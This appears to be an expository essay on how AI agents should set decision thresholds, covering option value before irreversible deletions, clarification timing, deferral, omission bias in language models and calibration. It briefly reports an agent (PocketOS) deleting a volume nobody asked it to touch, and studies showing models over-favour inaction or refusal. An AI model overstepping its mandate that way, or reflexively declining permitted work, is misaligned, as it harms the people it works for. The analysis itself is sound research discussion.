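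Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. In many cases, the sequential test needs at most half as many observations as a test that fixes the number in advance. But the proof covers only the two stated hypotheses. A drive that people use less often than a typical live one fits neither, and the sequential test can then need more observations than the fixed-number test. The agent should also not count a quiet weekend as two independent observations.

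QuantEcon sets the limits from penalties instead of error rates. The agent keeps observing while its probability lies between two cutoffs, which play the same role as the testing thresholds but allow for any number of further observations. In the lecture's example, the penalty is 25 for either wrong conclusion and 1.25 for each observation, and the best rule is to keep observing between 25.6% and 79.4%. In 500 simulated runs that started at 50%, the decision maker took 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the penalty for each observation led to fewer observations and more mistakes. If that penalty is too high, the two cutoffs merge into the action threshold.

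### Waiting before an irreversible step

An agent can also get evidence by waiting. Suppose a drive is 98% likely to be abandoned, and the agent can delete it today or wait a month. If the drive is in use, somebody will need it for the month-end accounts, so the agent will find out. Another month of storage fees lowers the gain from deleting an abandoned drive from 10 to 9.

Delete today: 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 = 6

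Wait, then delete if nobody has used it: 0.98 × 9 = 8.82

Waiting is better by 2.82. It gives up 0.98 in fees but avoids an average loss of 3.8 from deleting live drives. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. They usually credit Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, with applying it to irreversible decisions in work published in 1974.

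The one-step formula leaves out this value because it assigns 0 to leaving the drive alone, as if the agent could never return to the decision. An agent that leaves the drive alone today can still delete it next month, but it cannot undo a deletion. Once the agent can wait, the threshold for deleting today rises from 95% to 190/191, or about 99.5%.

Waiting helps here only because the agent will learn something and because a wrong deletion is so harmful. If the agent learned nothing in the month and then deleted the drive, waiting would be worth 5.02, less than deleting today. If the cloud provider could restore a deleted drive, so that a mistake lost only 10, deleting today would be worth 9.6, more than waiting. Waiting can still help when the evidence is imperfect. If only half of the live drives showed any activity within the month, it would be worth 6.92.

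Sometimes the agent can, on its own, make the step reversible. Suppose copying the drive to cheap storage costs 1 and reduces the harm of a wrong deletion from 190 to 10. Copying and then deleting is worth 8.6, nearly as much as waiting, and the agent can finish the job today.

Option value can also favour acting at once. An agent can re-enable a password that it disabled unnecessarily, but it can't get back customer data that an intruder copies while it waits.

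### Mistakes that later steps build on

An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time. If all its errors came instead from misunderstanding the task at the start, the same accuracy per step would mean that 98% of its runs contained no mistakes. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that accurate probabilities for single steps do not give an accurate probability for the whole task. In real agent runs of up to 50 steps, they found that errors at different steps were related.

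A mistake at the start can also waste all the work that follows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Suppose the agent was 90% sure of calendar quarters, and we count each wasted action as a loss of 1 and a question as a loss of 2. Each action then has an expected loss of only 0.1, so no single action seems to justify a question. But the expected loss over all 30 actions is 3, so the agent should ask before it starts.

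### When clarification comes too late

Gulati and colleagues measured how much receiving missing information helps an agent at different points in a task. They took 84 tasks whose instructions lacked something the agent needed, such as the goal, the source of the data (the "input") or a rule to follow (a "constraint"). Each agent received the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it normally needed with full instructions. In other runs it had the information from the start or never got it. The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

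The experiment used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2, in more than 6,000 runs. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents use software tools in short tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair code, and TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Benchmark and missing information | Given at the start | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Never given |
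|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped nearly as much 10% of the way through a task as at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%, when the success rate was 50%. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file and the agents assumed another format. Two of the three models had to discard three to five actions when told the right format halfway through, and all three had already finished in the wrong format by 90%. Missing inputs did less damage early on, partly because the agents could find some of them on their own, for example by searching a database for the right table.

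Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results for code repair contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the goal, input or constraint 90% of the way through still did better than agents that never got it. Agents did clearly worse with a very late answer than with none only for inputs on MCP-Atlas, at 25% against 33%, and that difference could be chance. Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, which probably explains why some agents did better with a late answer than with full instructions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement from getting an answer was statistically significant only for goals and constraints, and only when the missing information was critical and arrived no later than 30% of the way through.

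The researchers also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which three of the models could ask a simulated user questions. The prompt told the models that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues judge that these questions came too late to help when the goal was missing. But on this benchmark, telling agents the goal made no clear difference, however early they were told, and they rarely succeeded even with full instructions. The evidence that early answers matter comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, where nobody measured when the models would ask. Newer versions of all three models have since been released, and they may ask at different times.

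### Teaching an agent when it knows enough

An agent that can ask several questions should stop when another answer is no longer worth having. Liu, Qu and colleagues (*CaRT*, 2025) used pairs of nearly identical conversations to train language models to recognise this point. They started with simulated doctor-patient interviews. After each answer, a separate model attempted the diagnosis 50 times, and the researchers recorded how often it was right. They then selected answers that raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points.

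A conversation that ended with such an answer became an example of when to stop. The researchers then replaced its last question with one whose answer left the success rate below 30%, and labelled this version "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model, very small by current standards, on about 4,800 examples, including these pairs and earlier stages of the same conversations.

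Liu and colleagues used the pairs to keep the model from learning a shortcut. When they trained it on ordinary conversations, it became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Training on pairs made it much more likely to stop just after the answers that made a diagnosis possible.

The researchers tested the method on 261 new simulated conversations. Stopping where the CaRT model chose led to more correct diagnoses than stopping every conversation after the same average number of questions. The untrained model and the one trained on ordinary conversations did about as well as that fixed rule. On 233 conversations about skin diseases, a field they had kept for testing, CaRT's advantage was smaller, and the other two models did worse than the fixed rule. A similar method helped a small model solve more competition maths problems with less reasoning.

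It is less clear whether the written reasons help the model decide. In a test on 102 conversations, the untrained model correctly chose between stopping and continuing 57% of the time. Training on pairs without reasons raised this to 85%, and training with reasons raised it to only 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons nonetheless help the model generalise, citing its internal representations. That comparison used only about 30 test conversations, too few to settle the question. In their main tests, adding reasons did improve the results.

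CaRT also ignores the stakes. In an optional second round of training, the model earned a reward for stopping when the success rate was at least 50% and for continuing when it was lower. An agent that applied this cutoff to the drive would stop investigating at 50%, even though the best plan at that point is still to check the log and perhaps ask the owner.

### A threshold that moves during the task

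In Wald's test, the limits stay the same because the observer can always make another observation. If a task has a last step, the best threshold can change as that step approaches. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out how the threshold changes for a small language model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the system updates the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. It learns to do this from earlier answers that people or tests have marked right or wrong.

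Suppose the only alternatives are to hand over now or let the small model finish. The system should hand over when the small model's probability of success is below

q − γ / L + (tokens left) × κ / L

Here q is the larger model's chance of being right, L is the loss from a wrong answer, γ is the cost of handing over and κ is the cost of each token. At the last token, this rule is the same as Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferring to a person. At earlier tokens, the threshold is higher because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining tokens.

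Shaikh simulated answers of 40 tokens, with q at 90%, L at 1, γ at 0.15 and κ at 0.002. The formula gives a threshold of 83% at the first token and 75% at the last. But it leaves out the small model's option to write one more token, at a penalty of only 0.002, and hand over later if the evidence gets worse. With this option included, the best threshold starts at 2%, rises slowly to 8% and jumps to 75% at the last token. Waiting for evidence has option value here, as it does before deleting a drive.

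The three rules compared as follows in a simulation of 40,000 questions:

| Rule for handing over | Correct answers | Average cost, not counting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over now or let the small model finish | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Threshold that allows for handing over later | 96.0% | 0.111 |

A moving threshold was therefore much better than the simple formula but barely better than a well-chosen constant. It also doesn't always rise. When Shaikh increased the penalty per token to 0.02, the threshold stayed near 100% for the first 20 tokens, fell to about 20% near the 37th and rose to about 30% by the 39th.

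These results come from a simulation in which each token supplies independent evidence of a known quality. When Shaikh made 30% of the wrong answers look correct, accuracy dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over fewer questions because it classified those answers as correct.

Shaikh also tested real models on 257 short programming tasks, but with a constant threshold, so nobody has yet shown that the moving threshold works outside the simulation. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks on its own and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the system handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7% of all tasks. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned many answers early. A rule that let the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over needed about 40% more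 tokens for a similar result. These figures count tokens from both models equally, although the larger model uses more computing power per token, so they overstate the saving compared with using the small model alone.

Handing over early saves more tokens, but the system has to decide on worse evidence. With the real models, the estimated probability of success at the start of an answer was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the right answer higher only 51% of the time, compared with 76% by the end.

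Each of those programming tasks needed only one answer. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, tested small agents that took up to seven steps and could hand any step to a larger model. One threshold controlled when the agent stopped reasoning about a step, and another controlled when it deferred. The researchers judged 20 combinations of thresholds on whole tasks rather than single steps. They kept the combinations that passed statistical tests for a minimum success rate and a maximum share of deferred steps, then chose the one that needed the least reasoning. The chance of wrongly approving a combination is at most 10%, provided new tasks resemble the ones used for calibration.

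On simulated household tasks, this method succeeded more often than an agent that always reasoned in full before deciding whether to defer, and it used 64% less reasoning. Farzaneh and Simeone suggest that long reasoning made the small model too confident in bad actions, so it took steps itself that it should have handed over. Both thresholds stayed constant throughout each task, and the agents deferred to a larger model rather than a person.

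## Whether doing nothing should be the default

In every calculation so far, leaving an unused drive alone has counted as 0. That 0 is a baseline for measuring the other payoffs, and doing nothing can still cause harm. Suppose an abandoned drive still accepts connections under an old password, which makes it a security hole. Leaving it alone now loses 90 on average, while deleting it still gains 10. B is the difference between the two, so it rises from 10 to 100, and the action threshold falls from 95% to 190/290, or 66%.

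At a probability of 80%, deleting this drive loses 30 on average, but leaving it alone loses 72, so deletion is the better choice. An agent that deletes only when deletion has a positive expected value will still wait for 95%, because it ignores the loss from doing nothing.

The formula also gives the same answer when inaction leads to deletion. If a clean-up job will delete the ordinary drive tonight unless the agent cancels the job, cancelling gains 190 if the drive is in use and loses 10 if it is abandoned. The agent should cancel if the probability that the drive is in use is above 10/200, or 5%. It should let the job run only if it is more than 95% sure that the drive is abandoned, which is the threshold it would use when deciding whether to delete the drive.

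### Status-quo bias and omission bias

People often don't choose this way. Status-quo bias is a preference for the current state because it is current. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested for it with a questionnaire given to 486 students, mostly in their first year of business school. In one question, students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, Treasury securities and municipal bonds. For some students the inheritance was cash, and for others it was a portfolio already invested largely in one of the four options, which they were told they could switch without significant tax or commission.

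When the money came as cash, 32% chose municipal bonds. When it was already in municipal bonds, 47% kept them, and when it was in something else, only 21% switched to them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the answers to six such questions and estimated that an option half of people would choose if there were no status quo gets about 59% when it is the status quo and 41% when it is the alternative. The bias was weaker when people had a strong preference. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two groups of more than 300 Americans each, and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

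The bias also applied to people's own earlier decisions. Students playing airline managers chose a large or small fleet for each of two years, and could switch fleets between years for free. Given a forecast of bad conditions for the first year, 43% chose the large fleet. Given the same forecast for the second year, after a good forecast for the first, 57% did. These groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the difference could be due to chance. An agent that works in a loop is often in the same position, because its own earlier steps partly determine the current state of the task.

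Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes the best-known experiment, by Ritov and Baron in 1990. People imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Anyone who cares only about the child's survival should accept a vaccine risk of up to 9 in 10,000. Most people set their limit well below that. Their average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012), a reprint of the study, reports that people were even more reluctant if the deaths would fall in a particular risk group, although the overall risk was the same and no test could show who was in the group.

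A person who sets the limit at 5 instead of 10 treats a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from flu. An agent that gave double weight to harm from its own actions would raise its threshold for deleting the drive from 95% to 97.4%. Accepting no vaccine risk is equivalent to a threshold of 100%.

Not everyone shows omission bias. In a 1991 experiment that Baron and Ritov also describe, a tennis player wants an opponent to eat a salad dressing that the opponent is allergic to. In one ending the player recommends the dressing, and in the other the opponent happens to choose it and the player says nothing. Ten of 33 people thought the recommendation was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference.

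Status-quo bias and omission bias are easy to confuse because keeping things as they are usually requires no action. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated them with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred inaction, even though it brought change. When both options required action, Ritov and Baron found no preference for the status quo. But Schweitzer did find one in that situation, and so did Baron and Ritov in their 1994 experiments, so there are probably two separate effects. For the drive that a clean-up job is about to delete, status-quo bias favours cancelling the job, while omission bias favours letting it run.

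### Language models and moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) summarises their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, the researchers presented 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

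Some dilemmas involve a conflict between a person's own interests and other people's, such as whether to quit a job that they hate but that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in these dilemmas about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

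The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Cheung and colleagues asked about everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit in two opposite wordings. People's answers differed between the wordings by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports samples of 474 and 491 people for the studies that confirmed both biases.

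To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases. The version with no fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier concluded that efforts to make the model behave well as a chatbot had caused the biases. This is good evidence for Llama 3.1, but it covers only one family of models. If the explanation is right, people who rate a model's answers could pass on their own omission bias, and adding more raters would not remove it.

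### OMIT

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver says stop. The first question is whether to have the friend kill the deer, and the second is whether to stop the friend. A driver who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so the answers reflect a preference for inaction rather than for either outcome. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

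Across eight models, the share of pairs with omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones in the three families where the researchers could compare them. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Five more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18% and Grok 4.3 at 12%, had rates between 6% and 25%. A model with little omission bias can still choose inconsistently. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most action bias of the first eight models, at 23%.

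These rates are higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 pairs from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept those on which the viewpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged 30% on the selected pairs and 17% on a random sample of all 657.

The researchers also tried four instructions that might reduce the bias. The table gives averages for the eight models:

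| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved omission bias but more than doubled action bias. The effect was largest for Gemma 3 12B, whose omission bias fell from 55% to 10% while its action bias rose from 1% to 23%. Asking models to imagine the reversed default nearly doubled omission bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model gives a tentative answer first, it then uses its reasoning to justify that answer. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that prompts meant to counter biased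 judgement lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points in three older models, although their results pooled status-quo bias with other biases such as anchoring.

### "No" and inaction

In OMIT, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that favours the word will appear to favour inaction. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier-generation models leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. Replacing neutral A/B answers with "yes" and "no" in English increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

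*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that newer models have similar problems. Huang ran 1.35 million trials with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had the largest pull towards "no", at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Nearly all of that pull came from the word "no" itself and its position in the list. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had almost no such pull, but it favoured the affirmative verdict even when the labels were A and B.

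Some of what OMIT counts as omission or action bias may therefore be a reaction to the form of the question. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Cheung and colleagues found a preference for inaction as well as a lean towards "no". Huang suggests letting a model state its decision in its own words and having a second model classify it. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers.

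In all of these experiments, researchers ask a model what somebody should do in a moral dilemma. They don't give it tools or let it carry out its choice, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent cleaning up a cloud account. An agent may have been trained to finish tasks, which could make it more likely to act. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to touch, when leaving the credentials mismatch alone would have done much less harm. Testing an agent for omission bias would require giving it real commands to run, then repeating the test with the outcome of running none of them reversed.

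### Reasons for a cautious default

An agent may have good reasons to do nothing that are unrelated to bias. The most important is that it may lack the authority to act. A company can object to a deletion nobody requested even if the drive was abandoned. Suppose an unauthorised deletion does damage worth 6 to the owner's trust, whether or not the drive was abandoned. B then falls to 4, H rises to 196, and the threshold is 98%. If the damage is 10 or more, deletion isn't justified at any probability. But having authority can be a reason to act. An agent that the company has put in charge of closing security holes fails at its job if it leaves one open.

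Another reason is that the agent's estimate of the harm may be incomplete. A drive that looks like a forgotten backup might hold records that the company must keep by law. If one live drive in ten holds such records, and losing them does additional damage of 2,000, the average harm rises from 190 to 390 and the threshold rises to 97.5%. Leaving things alone can also have effects that the agent has missed, as with the old password. But people have usually lived with the current state long enough to have had a chance to notice its worst problems, whereas nobody has seen what happens after the deletion.

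Irreversible steps deserve extra caution because, as the example of waiting a month showed, they take away choices that the agent would have later.

The last reason is that many copies of an agent can make the same mistake. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives this as a reason for caution. Copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. Suppose copies of an agent are about to delete 100 of a company's drives, each 98% likely to be abandoned. If their errors are independent, the company will probably lose about two live drives. If all 100 deletions depend on one assumption about what the log means, there is a 98% chance that all are right and a 2% chance that all are wrong. The average gain is 600 in both cases, as long as each lost drive does the same damage.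 But losing 100 live drives at once might close the company. If that adds a loss of 50,000, the average result falls to −400.

The agents could also avoid this by deleting one drive and waiting to see whether anybody complains. If somebody would notice the mistake and the delay does no harm, this plan is worth 976 on average. Correlation also makes inaction riskier, because 100 copies could all decide to leave the same security hole open.

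### The cost of harm allowed

The reasons for caution are also reasons to change B, H or the options. Once the agent has made those changes, a general preference for inaction counts the reasons twice. For the drive with the security hole, a company that requires 99% certainty before deleting it is treating a wrong deletion as 99 times as bad as a missed one. Since B is 100, this puts the harm at 9,900, over 50 times the estimate of 190. If the owner can't explain the other 9,710, the threshold is probably too high. When an agent is 92% sure, leaving this drive alone is worse than deleting it by 76.8 on average.

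Harm from inaction is also harder to see. An owner whose drive has disappeared will complain the next morning and can blame the agent. If an intruder gets in through an old drive, the company may never find out, and if it does, it is likely to blame the intruder. A developer who adjusts an agent's threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too high.

A reversible step often gives most of the benefit of acting. Suppose the agent can close the security hole by blocking connections to the drive. Blocking gains 90 if the drive is abandoned and loses 5 if it is in use, because it interrupts somebody's work. If the probability that the drive is abandoned is 80%, blocking is worth 71 more than leaving the drive alone, and deletion is worth 42 more. Blocking is better than inaction above 5%, and deletion is better than blocking only above about 95%. The security hole is a strong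 reason to do something, but it hardly lowers the threshold for deletion if the agent can close the hole another way.

Developers' guidance on when to hold back differs in emphasis. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Anthropic's constitution treats excessive caution as a real downside, and says that pausing to ask a person for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

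Under Microsoft's rule, an agent that has no permission to delete the drive should report that it couldn't finish. OpenAI's principle asks the agent to consider what the person who asked for a tidy account wanted removed. Anthropic's is the closest to the threshold formula, because it requires weighing what is lost by pausing against the harm the step could do. But an agent that has permission, understands the request and is 92% sure still needs estimates of B and H to decide whether to delete the drive.

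### The mirror-frame test

OMIT's method can also show whether an agent's caution is justified. A tester gives the agent the same decision in two versions, or frames. The evidence and possible outcomes are the same in both, but the result of doing nothing is reversed. For the ordinary drive, one frame has nothing scheduled, and the other has a clean-up job that will delete the drive tonight.

| | Nothing scheduled | Clean-up job will delete the drive |
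|---|---|---|
| Correct choice at 92% | Leave the drive alone | Cancel the job |
| Correct choice at 98% | Delete the drive | Let the job run |
| Omission bias | Leave the drive alone | Let the job run |
| Action bias | Delete the drive | Cancel the job |

Caution about losing data is a preference about the outcome, so it should lead the agent to act in the second frame. If an agent leaves the drive alone because deletion is irreversible, but lets the job delete it on the same evidence, it is not being cautious about irreversible harm. It makes a mistake in one of the two frames unless the probability is exactly 95%. At either 92% or 98%, that mistake loses 6 on average.

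Repeating the test at different probabilities measures the size of the bias. An unbiased agent switches at 95% in both frames. An agent that counts harm from its own actions double deletes the drive only above 97.4%. It counts the storage fees from wrongly cancelling the job as 20 instead of 10, so it cancels only below 190/210, or 90.5%. Between 90.5% and 97.4%, it does nothing in either frame. An agent with no omission bias would switch at 97.4% in both frames if it believed a wrong deletion loses 380. A gap between the two thresholds therefore indicates bias, while a high threshold that is the same in both frames indicates a high estimate of the harm.

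The test works only if nothing else differs between the frames. A scheduled deletion may be evidence that the drive is abandoned, because somebody chose to schedule it. A 92% chance of abandonment is odds of 11.5 to 1, and the agent needs 19 to 1. If abandoned drives are at least 1.7 times as likely as live ones to be on the schedule, letting the job run is the right choice. The tester can remove this evidence by telling the agent that the job selects drives at random. Authority matters too, because an agent with no right to delete drives or cancel jobs should do neither and should tell the owner about the job. Lee and colleagues similarly never made the other person in a scenario the decision-maker's superior, because a model might then decline to intervene out of obedience.

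The tester should run the two frames in separate sessions and record which commands the agent runs, so that a preference for the word "no" can't affect the result. Asking the agent to imagine the other frame is a poor substitute, given the effect that instruction had in OMIT.

Testing for status-quo bias requires a different comparison, in which both choices require action. For example, the agent might have to enter "keep" or "delete" for each drive. In one version the drive is still running, and in the other it is already in a recycle bin and "keep" would restore it. If the agent enters "keep" more often for the running drive when the evidence and payoffs are the same, it is favouring the current state.

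## What a threshold requires of the agent's probabilities

In most of the calculations so far, the agent has known the true probability that a drive is abandoned, but a real agent has to estimate it. A threshold of 95% protects the company only if about 95% of the drives that the agent rates at 95% are abandoned.

### Calibrated probabilities

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Lin and colleagues express this as a condition on every probability p that the agent states:

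Pr(right, given a stated probability of p) = p

For example, 80% of the drives that a calibrated agent rates 80% likely to be abandoned are abandoned.

For a calibrated agent, comparing the stated probability with H / (H + B) is the best rule that uses only that probability. Among drives given the same probability, such a rule can only delete them all, leave them all alone or pick at random. Because the agent is calibrated, a share s of the drives it rates s are abandoned, so deleting them gains on average when s is above 95% and loses when s is below. Deleting the drives rated above 95% and leaving the others alone is therefore best at every probability, and so for all the drives together.

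Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, prove that no other cutoff does better for a calibrated predictor, whatever the costs. The agent can therefore use the same probabilities with different thresholds, such as 50% for attaching a label and 95% for deleting a drive. If the costs change, the company only has to move the threshold. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) contrasts this with methods that build the costs into a model's training.

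### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated agent can still be useless for choosing which drives to delete. Suppose a company has 1,000 drives that look unused, of which 920 are abandoned, and one agent states 92% for every drive. It is calibrated, but 92% is below the threshold, so it deletes nothing and gains nothing. A second agent rates 800 drives at 99.5%, of which 796 are abandoned, and the other 200 at 62%, of which 124 are abandoned. It is also calibrated, but it deletes the 800 drives and gains 796 × 10 − 4 × 190 = 7,200.

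The second agent's probabilities better separate abandoned drives from live ones, a property called discrimination. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen abandoned drive than to a randomly chosen live one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 50% for the first agent, the same as random guessing, and 91% for the second.

An agent can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gives every abandoned drive a 60% probability of being abandoned and every live one 40%, its AUROC is 100%, but it never deletes anything when the threshold for deletion is above 60%.

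The value of discrimination depends on the agent's other options. If both agents can check the access log or ask the owner, the first checks the log for every drive and gains 7.9 per drive on average. The second deletes the 800 drives, asks about the other 200 and gains an average of 8.0. The difference is small because the first agent can use the log to do most of the sorting it couldn't do on its own.

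### The cost of a wrong probability

Suppose a drive is 90% likely to be abandoned, and the agent can either leave it alone, ask the owner, check the log and act on what it shows, or delete the drive. Checking the log is best and gains 7.7 on average. The table shows what happens if the agent states a different probability.

| Stated probability | What the agent does | Average result | Lost compared with checking the log |
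|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Leaves the drive alone | 0 | 7.7 |
| 50% | Asks the owner | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 75% | Checks the log | 7.7 | 0 |
| 99% | Checks the log | 7.7 | 0 |
| 99.7% | Deletes the drive | −10 | 17.7 |

An error in the agent's probability matters only if it changes what the agent does. Stating 75% instead of 90% is harmless, because the agent checks the log in both cases. But the difference between 99% and 99.7% is worth 17.7, because the agent stops checking the log at 99.5%.

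When the agent can only delete the drive or leave it alone, an error that puts its stated probability on the wrong side of the threshold loses (H + B) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. For the drive, the loss is 2 per percentage point. An agent that states 96% loses 2 by deleting if the true probability is 94%, and 10 if it is 90%.

Small errors in an agent's probabilities therefore do the most harm when the stakes are high. Rothblum and Yona illustrate this with a predictor that always states 100% but is right slightly less often. Suppose an agent always states 100% and is right 98% of the time. If B and H are both 10, it should act anyway, so the error is harmless. If B is still 10 but H is 1,990, the threshold is 99.5%, and acting loses 30 on average.

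The most common summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, does not account for the stakes. To calculate it, researchers sort cases into bins by stated probability, measure the gap between average stated probability and actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) used 15 bins and 7,800 decision problems to compare models trained to output probabilities. The models' errors ranged from 2.4 to 19.3 percentage points.

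An agent could show zero error in such a test and still choose the wrong action. The top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%. Suppose an agent rates half the drives in it at 94% when the truth is 98%, and the other half at 99.7% when the truth is 95.7%. The two errors cancel, so the test shows no error in that bin. But the agent deletes the drives rated 99.7% without checking the log, and loses an average of 7 on each compared with checking.

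### Calibration for particular decisions

Several researchers have therefore defined calibration in terms of the decisions people make with the probabilities. In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) consider forecasts of a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might book a new patient if the current one is likely enough to leave within three days. Such forecasts are calibrated on average if the true stay is shorter than the forecast's median half of the time, and likewise for every other percentile. Threshold calibration requires this to hold separately for the cases where the hospital would book and the cases where it would not, wherever it sets the cutoff. The researchers prove that the hospital can correctly predict the average loss from its rule before using it if and only if the forecasts meet this condition.

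Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, deal with predictions with more than two possible outcomes. They call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of decision rules if its predicted average loss for each rule equals the actual average loss. A decision maker who picks the option with the lowest predicted loss then can't reduce their average loss by switching to another rule in the set. This guarantee doesn't extend to individual cases.

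With more than two outcomes, calibration of the agent's best guess isn't enough. If drives are 90% likely to be abandoned, deleting them gains an average of 8 when the rest hold restorable copies, but loses an average of 28 when the rest hold live data. Zhao and colleagues show that calibration of the best guess supports only one kind of decision, the choice in Chow's rule between giving that guess and saying "I don't know", where every wrong answer has the same loss. Calibrating every combination of probabilities would support any decision, but the data required grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Limiting the number of actions makes the data requirement manageable, although *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the computation can still be impractical even with two actions.

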